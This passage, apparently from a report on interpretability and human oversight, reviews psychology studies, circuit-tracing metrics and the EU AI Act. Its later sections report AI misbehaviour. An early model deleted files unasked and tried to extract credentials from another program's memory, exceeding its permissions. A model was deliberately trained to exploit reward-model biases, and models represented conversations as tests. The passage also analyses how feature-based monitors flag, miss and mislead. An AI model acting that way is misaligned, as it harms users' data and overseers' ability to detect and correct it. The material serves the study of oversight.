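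Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part under supervision by video, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. The crowd workers first studied the estimates without explanations. Both groups then saw a table of estimates for 16 applicants at a time, with details that raised the risk shaded red and those that lowered it shaded blue. They could also load more applicants or invent their own. Afterward they wrote an account of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its estimates, and saw their results.

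After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the details. A 7 meant they thought they also knew the exact effect of each value and how the details interacted.

| Stage just completed | Supervised participants | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Studying estimates without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
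| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the supervised participants got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the crowd workers got 2.66. Random guessing would have given 1.86, only about one fewer, since six questions had five possible answers and two had three. These scores slightly understate how well participants did, because many wrong answers were close. When participants chose among five ranges of risk, each covering about 20 percentage points, they missed by slightly more than one range on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

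Making the predictions did not significantly change either group's ratings, though the averages rose slightly. Ratings fell clearly in both groups after people saw their results, and 45% of the supervised participants and 67% of the crowd workers lowered theirs by at least one point. The crowd workers' final average was lower than their average before they saw any explanations.

Some of these changes have more than one possible cause. The crowd workers' ratings rose significantly after they explored the explanations, but by then they had also spent more time with the model and been able to try out invented applicants. The experiment also can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's predictions, because everyone saw explanations before the test. The results page displayed the explanation for each case along with the correct answer, so people may have been reacting to more than their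 scores. But how far their ratings fell depended on how many answers they had got right, which suggests that the scores mattered.

In the original experiments, writing an explanation exposed the illusion. Here, writing an explanation of the model significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only in the supervised group. That group spent an average of 10.9 minutes on the explanation, while the crowd workers spent 6.7. Chromik and colleagues think self-explanation corrects overconfidence only in people who are willing to make the effort. That is plausible, but the two groups came from different populations, and people may rate themselves more modestly when someone is watching.

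Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. One decided that credit history affected the estimate independently of everything else, then found an applicant who didn't fit. Some remembered rules such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" but missed that another detail, such as gender, also had an effect. Like an overly broad feature description, these rules fit the cases people had looked at but leave out a condition that matters in others.

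The experiment suggests that a simulation test corrects overconfidence only if someone scores it and shows the result to the person who took it. People apparently can't judge how accurate their predictions are just by making them. This fits Hase and Bansal's finding that students' ratings of an explanation did not show whether the students could predict the model's behavior.

In interpretability research, people who read a feature description seldom have to make predictions from it. A language model does that, and readers see at most its score. The score may make readers more confident in their own understanding, even if they would score lower, as people did in Chiaburu and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs.

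The test also has to include difficult cases. A reader who correctly predicts the passages in which a feature is most active will probably become more confident, but won't learn how badly they predict weak activations. Feedback from an easy test could therefore strengthen the illusion.

### Getting by with coarse knowledge

Keil accepts that most people's knowledge of how things work is full of gaps and contradictions, but argues that it often serves them well. People who know almost nothing about plumbing can still use a toilet and call a plumber when it breaks. Keil calls this reliance on other people's knowledge the division of cognitive labour.

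Scientists also rely on other people's expertise. Most cognitive scientists who use brain scanners have only a modest technical understanding of how the signals become an image, and they trust specialists to handle it. A molecular biologist may depend on experts in X-ray crystallography, bioinformatics and organic chemistry, who depend on experts of their own. This works because scientists are good at judging when to rely on others and whom to trust. A cell biologist doesn't need an expert to confirm that a cell is moving, and a neuroscientist will ignore an astrologer's theory of the brain, however sincere. Keil's *Running on Empty?* argues that even children fill gaps in their knowledge by using their sense of broad causal patterns and ways of judging experts and explanations.

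On this view, an overseer could rely on a rough idea of what a feature does if someone else understood it better and the overseer knew whom to ask. But there may be no such person. A plumber can take a toilet apart, but the best available authority on a feature may be a language model that read 40 passages and wrote a sentence about them. Keil also judges a science partly by whether it helps people intervene to get the results they want, and intervention tests of features have had mixed success. Even if people are right to rely on experts about most things, they may be wrong to rely on feature descriptions in the same way.

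In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) questions whether scientists' incomplete understanding should count as an illusion. Every scientific explanation is incomplete, so scientists would be deceiving themselves only if they forgot that. Heck recommends treating explanations as provisional and exposing their weaknesses with formal models and preregistration, which commits researchers to a plan before they see the results. A scored simulation test resembles preregistration because the reader must commit to a prediction before learning the real activation.

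None of the experiments above tested interpretability researchers on the features they study. A study by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Chromik and colleagues, comes closer. Data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts produced by interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. Technical training therefore doesn't reliably protect people from overrating their understanding, but those tools explained a model's outputs, and researchers who work on features every day may be more careful. A simple, direct test would have researchers rate their understanding of a feature, predict its activations in new passages and the effect of switching it off, then see their scores and rate their understanding again.

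## Do predictable parts make a predictable whole?

Someone who can predict every part of a system may still be unable to predict the system, because that also requires knowing how the parts combine. People often misjudge how parts combine, even when there are only two and they understand both.

### One inflow and one outflow

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Of these students, 96% found the minute when the most people entered, and 95% found the minute when the most left. But only 44% could say when the most people were in the store, and only 31% when the fewest were. All the students had taken calculus, although the questions didn't require it.

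If *I* people enter and *O* people leave during minute *t*, the number in the store is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + I_t - O_t$$

The store keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines on the graph cross. The most common mistake, which 29% of the students made, was to choose the minute when the store was filling fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a total rises and falls in step with whatever flows into it.

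Another group received a simpler version with only 12 minutes. These are five of them:

| Minute | People entering | People leaving | Change in that minute | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

The store fills fastest in minute 2 and the most people enter in minute 4, but the store is fullest at minute 7. Students who saw these numbers as a line graph got 52% and 41% right on the two questions about the total, not significantly better than students did with 30 minutes of data. Tables and written lists didn't help either, though bar graphs may have helped a little.

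Carelessness doesn't explain the mistakes. In another experiment, 32 undergraduates could leave early once they got every answer right, and the experimenter told them after each attempt which answers were wrong. Those who succeeded needed several attempts, and some still had a wrong answer after an hour. Cronin and colleagues also asked 37 students how many people would be in an empty store after each minute if ten entered and five left every minute. Nearly half got this wrong, and most of these students wrote 5 for every minute instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

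None of the students had to predict the parts, because the graph gave them the exact numbers. They failed only at combining them.

### Following a chain of parts

Machines with several moving parts cause a different problem. In *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, Hegarty and Sims (1994) showed students drawings of ropes and pulleys and asked them to judge statements about what would happen when someone pulled the free end of the rope, such as "The upper left pulley turns counterclockwise." They compared 16 students who had done well on a test of spatial ability with 17 who had done badly.

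The students with low spatial ability made more mistakes about parts that were further along the chain of causes:

| Position of the part | Errors, first pulley system | Errors, second pulley system |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 2% | 2% |
| Middle | 8% | 22% |
| End | 42% | 31% |

Guessing would produce errors about 50% of the time. The students with high spatial ability made few errors wherever the part was. Both groups took longer on later parts, about 11 seconds for the last ones compared with 7 for the first.

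In a second experiment, Hegarty and Sims also tracked people's eyes. Hegarty's review of this research, *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*, reports that people look at the part in question and at earlier parts in the chain, but not at later ones. Although all the parts of a pulley system move at once, people seem to work out the motion of one part, then use it to work out the next.

This method requires remembering what each part is doing. Hegarty's *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning* presents a computer model of the process. The model worked out the motion of every part of a simple two-pulley system when its working memory could hold four items. When it could hold only three, the model stopped partway along the chain unless it discarded parts it no longer needed. People can also save memory by writing on the diagram, and those with low spatial ability who did so made fewer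 errors. However, only about half of the people who were allowed to make notes did so, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

An overseer who traces a language model's behaviour from feature to feature would have to follow a longer chain with many branches. Notes and software would help, but the overseer would still have to get each step right.

### Controlling a factory without being able to explain it

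People can also learn to control a system without being able to say how it works. In experiments by Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, they managed simulations such as a sugar factory by deciding how many workers to employ. The factory followed this equation:

$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1}$$

Here *P* is the output in thousands of tons and *W* is the number of workers in hundreds. Both stay between 1 and 12, and on two-thirds of turns the output is randomly 1,000 tons too high or too low.

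The goal was usually 9,000 tons. Suppose the last output was 6,000 tons, the manager employs 900 workers, and there are no random changes. The output rises to 12,000 tons. If the manager keeps 900 workers, it falls back to 6,000, then rises to 12,000 again. A constant workforce therefore makes the output swing up and down unless the output is already at the right level for that workforce.

Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering questions about them. In nine of ten comparisons, people who controlled the systems better tended to give worse answers, although only one of these correlations was statistically significant on its own. Some psychologists took this as evidence that people had learned to control the factory through a separate, unconscious process.

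Berry later helped test a simpler explanation. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, point out that good controllers keep the factory near its target, so they see fewer of the combinations of workers and output that the questions cover. In an experiment with 38 students, those who had seen more combinations in the second half of the task answered more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.37) and were on target less often (−0.40).

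A second experiment fitted this explanation less well. The researchers gave one group a new target in each round, so these people saw more combinations than a group whose target stayed the same. But they averaged only 8.2 correct answers out of 24, compared with 9.7 in the other group. The range of what people see probably matters, but it can't be the only factor.

Under either explanation, an overseer who has kept an AI system behaving well for months may know little about what it would do in situations the overseer has always avoided.

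The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied people running much larger systems. In his best-known experiment, described in *The Logic of Failure*, 48 people each served as mayor of a simulated town called Lohhausen for ten simulated years. Some made the town prosper and others ruined it. The successful mayors tested their assumptions more often and paid more attention to how a decision in one area would affect the others. Lohhausen has so many variables that overload alone could explain the failures. The department store is a useful comparison because it has only one total and two flows, and people still get it wrong.

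### A chip with no hidden parts

In these experiments, people had limited time and limited knowledge of the system. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, removed both limits. They studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early video game consoles. The simulation reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. They recorded the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

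"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any of the other 385 affected only one or two games. Those transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which different games happen to need at different times, but a researcher who saw only the results of the removals might wrongly conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong, one of the three games.

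Jonas and Kording next compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors tracked brightness closely, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they examined directly helped set it. The relationship probably came from differences between stages of the game. A description such as "active when the last pixel is bright" might have predicted the activity of these transistors well and still been wrong about what they do.

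The researchers also looked at 64 transistors together. Assuming that each transistor switched independently gave very poor predictions of how many would switch at the same time, even though most pairs had almost no correlation, which had suggested independence.

Some methods did find real features of the chip, including its clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. But they missed the hierarchy that electrical engineering students learn, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of a unit that does arithmetic. They also did not reveal that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. The analyses missed this even though Jonas and Kording had complete data and could predict every transistor's behavior by running the simulation.

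The experiment doesn't show that interpretability research must fail in the same way. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of three games, and they think that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Researchers can use prompts to isolate one task in a language model much more easily than neuroscientists can isolate one in a brain. Features may also have more specific meanings than transistors do. Still, the chip is a clear case where knowing everything the parts did was not enough to explain the whole.

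### Interactions and accumulated errors

When features interact, predicting each one separately can be useless. Suppose a model classifies one-line film reviews and has two features, one active on the word "bad" and the other on "not".

| Review | "Bad" feature | "Not" feature | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | Inactive | Inactive | Positive |
| The film was bad | Active | Inactive | Negative |
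| The film was not good | Inactive | Active | Negative |
| The film was not bad | Active | Active | Positive |

The output is negative when exactly one feature is active. If *a* and *b* are 1 when the features are active and 0 when they are not, and *y* is 1 for a negative output, then

$$y = a + b - 2ab$$

If the four reviews are equally common, knowing whether the "bad" feature is active doesn't help predict the output, because half the reviews are negative either way. The same is true of the "not" feature. Even someone who knows whether both features are active needs the rule for combining them.

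Such a rule is easy to miss when features are rare. Suppose each feature is active in 1% of texts, independently of the other. Someone who believes either feature makes the output negative will be wrong only when both are active, which happens in one text in 10,000. Their predictions would look almost perfect on a random sample of texts but would be wrong for every "not bad".

Small errors can also add up. Suppose 50 features are active at a token and someone predicts each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of getting all 50 right is

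$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8%. On average they would get two or three wrong. To get all 50 right even half the time, they would need to be right about 98.6% of the time on each feature. The predictor that EleutherAI used to replace an encoder was nowhere near this.

The 8% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If all the errors happened on the same difficult texts, the person could get all 50 features right 95% of the time. If the errors were spread as widely as possible, the person might never get all 50 right. A mistake about a feature also matters only if that feature affects the output.

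### When the whole is easier to predict

Wholes can also be much easier to predict than their parts. If an output depends on the sum of many small contributions, independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose someone predicts 50 equal contributions, each with a typical error of 20%. The typical error in the total is

$$\frac{20\%}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 2.8\%$$

This works only if the contributions simply add up and the errors don't all go in the same direction. If every description overstated its feature's contribution by 20%, the total would also be 20% too high.

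Redundancy also makes the whole easier to predict. Suppose any one of three active features is enough to make a model refuse a request. Someone who recognizes each feature 95% of the time, with independent errors, will miss all three only once in 8,000 cases, so they can predict nearly every refusal. But if they switched off one feature to see what it did, the model would still refuse, and they might wrongly conclude that the feature had no role.

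Sometimes a simple rule lets people predict the whole without simulating each part. In research that Hegarty reviews, people asked which way the last gear in a row would turn began by imagining the gears moving one by one. After a while they noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, and they stopped imagining the gears. The rule implies that every odd-numbered gear turns the same way as the first, so the 101st gear is as easy to predict as the third.

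Computer chips are organized in a hierarchy, so a programmer who tells a chip to add 2 and 3 can predict the result without knowing what any transistor will do. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a response to Jonas and Kording, suggests that a description of each module and its connections might satisfy an engineer. It adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy that allows such a description. The same uncertainty applies to language models, because training, rather than an engineer, determined how their parts work together.

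### How complete are descriptions of circuits?

Interpretability researchers call a set of interacting features a circuit, and they have developed methods for tracing circuits. The studies below do this with transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the input to one of a model's MLPs (the blocks that process each token between the steps that combine information across tokens) and uses a few features to approximate the MLP's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs.

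Researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder and draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the model's output, and the connections show how strongly each node directly affects another. Researchers also add error nodes, which no one can interpret, for the part of the MLPs' output that the features fail to reproduce.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such graphs the features account for. They trained transcoders for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B and tested them on 100 prompts. Their best transcoder had a completeness score of 0.90. On average, 90% of the direct influence on a node came from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that mattered more for the output. The replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that researchers can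 trace back to the prompt without meeting an error node, was only 0.62.

The two scores differ for much the same reason that people lose accuracy along a chain of pulleys. If 10% of the influence comes from an error node at each step, then after five steps only

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

remains explained. Real graphs have paths of many lengths, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a description can be nearly complete at every step and still leave out more than a third of the whole.

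*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement, for two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differed. Zhuo and colleagues also tested only prompts where the model correctly predicted the next token, so their scores don't show how well such graphs explain mistakes.

These scores cover all the active features, which are far too many for a person to follow. Zhuo's transcoder has 360 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt would involve about 3,600. Researchers therefore simplify the graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, describes a procedure that typically reduces each circuit to 30 to 50 named groups of features.

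Simplifying a circuit can remove much of what makes it work. Researchers test for this by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model still behaves as before. *MechRL* (2026) scores the result as faithfulness, where 1 is a perfect match with the full model and 0 is no better than cutting every connection. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which the circuits that researchers interpreted scored only 0.21 on a similar measure. Removing the error nodes also severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable part depended on a part that people couldn't interpret.

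Other tests are more encouraging. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a small language model with transcoders in place of its MLPs gave the same most probable next token as the original 98.7% of the time. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs under study in FLUX.1, an image model, with transcoders and did not correct for errors. The new images differed from the originals but were qualitatively the same. Transcoders can evidently preserve most of a model's ordinary behaviour.

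A replacement model can produce the same outputs as the original in a different way. Zhuo and colleagues cite an observation by Georg Lange and others that features in a cross-layer transcoder's early layers can contribute to all later layers with little added penalty. In Zhuo's transcoder, fewer than one feature per token was active in the last layer, partly because earlier features already did some of that layer's work. A graph may therefore show an early feature affecting the output directly even though the original model used several steps in between. Someone who relied on the graph might predict the output correctly but be wrong about the effect of changing one of those steps.

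Most of these graphs also leave out how the model selects which earlier tokens to use. Researchers usually keep these selections, called attention patterns, fixed at their values for the original prompt. In the film example, a graph for "not bad" could show how "not" affected the output but not why the model connected it with "bad". Someone might need to know why to predict what the model would do with "not only bad but boring".

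## What does an overseer need to know, and can features supply it?

People oversee AI systems to prevent harm, so a feature description is useful to them only if it helps them do that. Laws and research on oversight mostly call for knowledge of what a system does and what someone can do about it, and contain little about its internal parts.

### What the law and researchers require

The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation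 bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply it from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Garrigues. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives unfinished technical standards as one reason for the delay.

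Article 14 does not require anyone to know about features. It mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what can help people interpret an output. Someone who oversees a hiring system may need to know that it marks down applicants with career breaks, but could learn this by comparing applications.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* sets out four conditions for an effective overseer. The first is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation. The second is causal power, which means being able to make a real difference, so a broken stop button provides none. The third is self-control, which an overseer lacks if the job is too dull for anyone to stay focused on. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. The paper argues that the first three together make a person morally responsible, and sums up its view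 as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions."

Feature descriptions can contribute to epistemic access. They may also add to causal power if the overseer can change the features, but they don't help if the overseer is bored or unwilling. The paper's broad account of epistemic access says an overseer should know what the system is doing, what the risks are, how they could influence it, what each intervention would do and which result would be best. They don't need perfect knowledge, only enough to reduce the risk.

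In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Taking away someone's power to act may therefore also weaken their sense of understanding. But this result concerns how people felt, and people judge their own understanding poorly.

What an overseer needs to know also depends on when they can act. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person whose approval is required for every decision from one who can step in but whose silence lets the system continue. They count oversight in the AI Act's sense as the second kind. Such an overseer may watch in real time, review past decisions, or set limits in advance. For example, nobody can correct a car's emergency braking as it happens, but someone can adjust its sensitivity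 beforehand.

This limits which interpretability tools an overseer can use. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. NLAs are therefore better suited to investigating past behaviour than to monitoring a busy system live. Features take much less compute and could be used for both.

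Baum and Laux also ask whether the overseer's judgement is independent of the machine. A radiologist who reads a scan and then compares that reading with an AI system's output has formed a separate opinion, but an overseer who sees a transcript only through machine-written feature labels has not, and will probably repeat any mistake in the labels.

### Five tasks

Suppose a company uses a coding assistant that occasionally deletes files without permission. The overseer has to anticipate when this might happen, notice when it does, find the cause, choose an intervention and check that it worked. The table shows what each task requires and how much a description helps if it only predicts a feature's activations.

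| Task | What the overseer needs to know | What the description provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate behaviour | What the assistant will do in new situations | Whether the feature will be active, but not what the assistant will do |
| Notice something unusual | What normal work looks like and how often an alarm is real | A possible alarm |
| Find the cause | Which inputs, parts or training data made the difference | Ideas to test |
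| Choose an intervention | What each possible change would do | Very little |
| Check that it worked | Whether the behaviour has stopped and what else has changed | A second measurement to compare with behaviour |

An overseer who wants to use a feature to predict behaviour needs to know how the situation affects the feature and how the feature affects behaviour. Activation prediction covers only the first. It also has to improve on simpler methods. An overseer who has seen the assistant delete files whenever the disk is full can predict, without looking inside the assistant, that it will do so again.

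Internal activity can still contain early signs of trouble. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares an early version's internal activity just before destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files without being asked, with its activity just before it stopped to think in otherwise similar sessions. On average, directions associated with positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions, and those associated with negative emotions or careful personalities were less active.

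Few people would guess from the label "peaceful" that higher activity in this feature meant a greater risk of lost files. The researchers had to compare the feature's activity with the model's behaviour to find this out. The average difference also doesn't show how many individual accidents an overseer could have predicted.

### From an alarm back to a situation

In a simulatability test, a person judges how likely a feature is to be active in a given situation. An overseer usually has to do the reverse and infer the situation from the fact that the feature is active.

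These probabilities can be very different. Suppose a feature is active in 90% of cases where the assistant is about to do something harmful and in 1% of ordinary cases, and that 1 case in 10,000 is harmful. In a million cases, the numbers would be:

| | Harmful cases | Ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Feature active | 90 | 9,999 |

The probability that an alarm is real is then

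$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real, yet the description "active when the assistant is about to do something harmful" would correctly predict whether the feature is active in 99% of cases. The rarity of harm has the same effect here as the rarity of active features did when EleutherAI tried to replace an encoder with descriptions.

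The calculation is easier to apply to other cases in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{90\%}{1\%}$$

The alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 90. If the odds were 1:9,999, they become about 1:111. But if the overseer is investigating a transcript that already has a 1 in 10 chance of being harmful, the alarm raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. A feature that is a poor general alarm can therefore still be good evidence in an investigation.

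Even with the poor alarm, reviewers would find 90 of the 100 harmful cases by reading only the 10,089 flagged ones, about 1% of all cases. At a minute per case, this would still take 168 hours, so they would need a way to narrow the list further.

Anthropic used such a process while training Mythos Preview. The researchers chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, distress and unsafe behaviour, and regularly sampled transcripts from training. They flagged a transcript if any feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Each feature would therefore flag about 1% of transcripts like those in the reference set, even if they were all harmless. Twenty features with independent false alarms would together flag about 18%.

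A language model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model under study reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. In both cases, a description such as "text about deception" would be correct, and a reader who predicted the activation would pass a simulation test. The false alarm comes from assuming that the model is doing whatever the feature represents.

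This also limits how much a second feature can help. If two features each had the error rates in the example and made independent mistakes, the probability of harm would rise to about 45% when both were active. But a story about a burglary could easily activate features for both theft and stealth, so the second feature would add little evidence of harm.

After the automated sorting, people reviewed the most worrying groups. One flagged transcript came from an exercise in which the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it did. The feature led the researchers to an exercise that might have taught the model to ignore implied restrictions, though the label doesn't show that the model felt guilty. Anthropic describes this and other successes but doesn't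 say how many harmful transcripts the features missed, so readers can't work out the equivalent of the 90% in the example.

Anthropic did estimate how often false alarms occur for a different question, whether Mythos Preview represented a conversation as a test. It looked for signs of this in the text produced by an NLA's verbalizer, and found them in seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from ordinary coding work at the company. In safety tests, the model showed such signs in 7.6% of turns, mostly in its activations but not in its own words. If false alarms were equally common in both settings, they would account for fewer than 1 in 20 of the turns flagged in the tests. Anthropic warns, however, that they may be more common in real conversations about serious matters than in routine coding. The verbalizer's results also agreed only weakly with those of a probe, a simpler detector built by comparing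 activations on two sets of prompts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the same kind in two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. Both were conversations about designing tests. Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents something as a test, so the researchers changed prompts in ways that should make this more or less likely. For example, they rewrote a chemistry exam question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Across 11 sets of tests, more realistic prompts produced as many signs or fewer, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. This supports using the NLA to compare one test with another, but a 20% rate of signs doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

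### Finding a cause

In pre-release checks on Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model a simple arithmetic problem and a tool for running code. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that earlier result. The two relevant features, one for numbers ending in 91 and one for numbers ending in 92, were both active, so a reader who predicted both activations perfectly still wouldn't know which had determined the answer. An attribution graph showed that the model's early answer had more influence than the tool's result.

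The best example of finding a cause began with NLA text, which often gets details wrong. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that mentioned vodka got an answer in Russian. The NLA's text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

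Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the NLA's text mentioned the right language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat the user as a native speaker of that language on very little evidence. The researchers suspected that some training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

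The unreliable text was useful here because the researchers could check the idea it suggested. They looked for a pattern across several transcripts, edited a prompt and inspected the training data, so they didn't have to trust any single sentence. Finding the faulty examples is strong evidence for their explanation, though retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether the examples caused the behaviour.

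A single success doesn't show how often NLAs help, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared tools in a controlled experiment. AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately given a fault. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit most of them. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model had learned about these biases, which is harder than noticing that it added chocolate to unlikely recipes.

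Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. Typically, they got the model to show one of its habits and then found NLA text that described the habit as a known bias of reward models. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for particular habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea that linked them. Accurate descriptions of the other features can't make up for a missing one, and the autoencoder did not reliably improve the agents' results. It had learned its features from generic text that did not include the invented documents.

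The advantage of NLAs depended on which data the agents could search. Agents that could search the first-stage training text found the invented documents almost at once, and an NLA gave them no benefit. The NLA also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights may have contained knowledge of the documents. The researchers also extended an earlier grading scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The old scheme undervalued such evidence, so the change was reasonable, but it may have favoured NLAs.

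### Choosing a change and checking it

To choose an intervention, an overseer has to know what its effects would be. A feature's label can be a bad guide to this, as a coding session with an early version of Mythos Preview shows. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model had no credentials for signing. When the user insisted, it searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was most active when the model proposed tools for doing this.

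Turning the feature down, the obvious remedy, greatly reduced the search for credentials, and the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. But turning the feature up also greatly reduced the search, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other cases, Anthropic found that a moderate increase made bad behaviour more common and a larger one made it less common.

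Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both a risky action and its wrongness. A small increase may make the action more salient, while a larger one triggers a refusal. Whether or not this is right, an overseer who knew when the feature was active would not have known whether to increase or decrease it, or by how much. The emotional directions had equally unexpected effects. Making the model more "peaceful" or "relaxed" increased destructive actions, apparently because it spent less time deliberating.

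Checking an intervention requires comparing behaviour with and without it. Anthropic's researchers took real sessions that had ended in a destructive action, cut them off just before that point, and had the model continue them many times. An overseer could test a repair the same way, but rare behaviour takes many runs to rule out. Even if nothing destructive happened in 200 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% takes about 300 runs with no failures.

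A fall in a feature's activity is weaker evidence of success, because the behaviour may have other causes. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, so an overseer can't assume that an intervention tested on one version of a model will have the same effect on the next. The company chose not to train the model directly on feature activations. This helps keep them useful as a separate check, since training a model to keep a feature inactive could remove the signal without removing the behaviour.

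### What people ask for when they oversee AI

Anthropic's audits are case studies of experts exploring features in their own work. The audits had no comparison group, so they can't show how much longer these experts would have taken without features, or how many false leads they followed.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what overseers want by having four groups of three experts in computer science or psychology check an AI system's grading of student tests in workshops. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches that helped them decide where to look, such as working out the system's strengths and weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades.

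The participants wanted a clear role, insight into the system's abilities and decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with the system and other overseers. Features could help provide that insight if they showed, for example, that the system was giving points for long answers regardless of content. But the participants worked from printed tests, so the study can't show whether features would have helped. Someone with 15 seconds per answer would also have no time to study dozens of feature descriptions. A short warning about the kinds of answers the system grades badly might be more useful, even if researchers needed features to discover the problem.

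### How to judge interpretability

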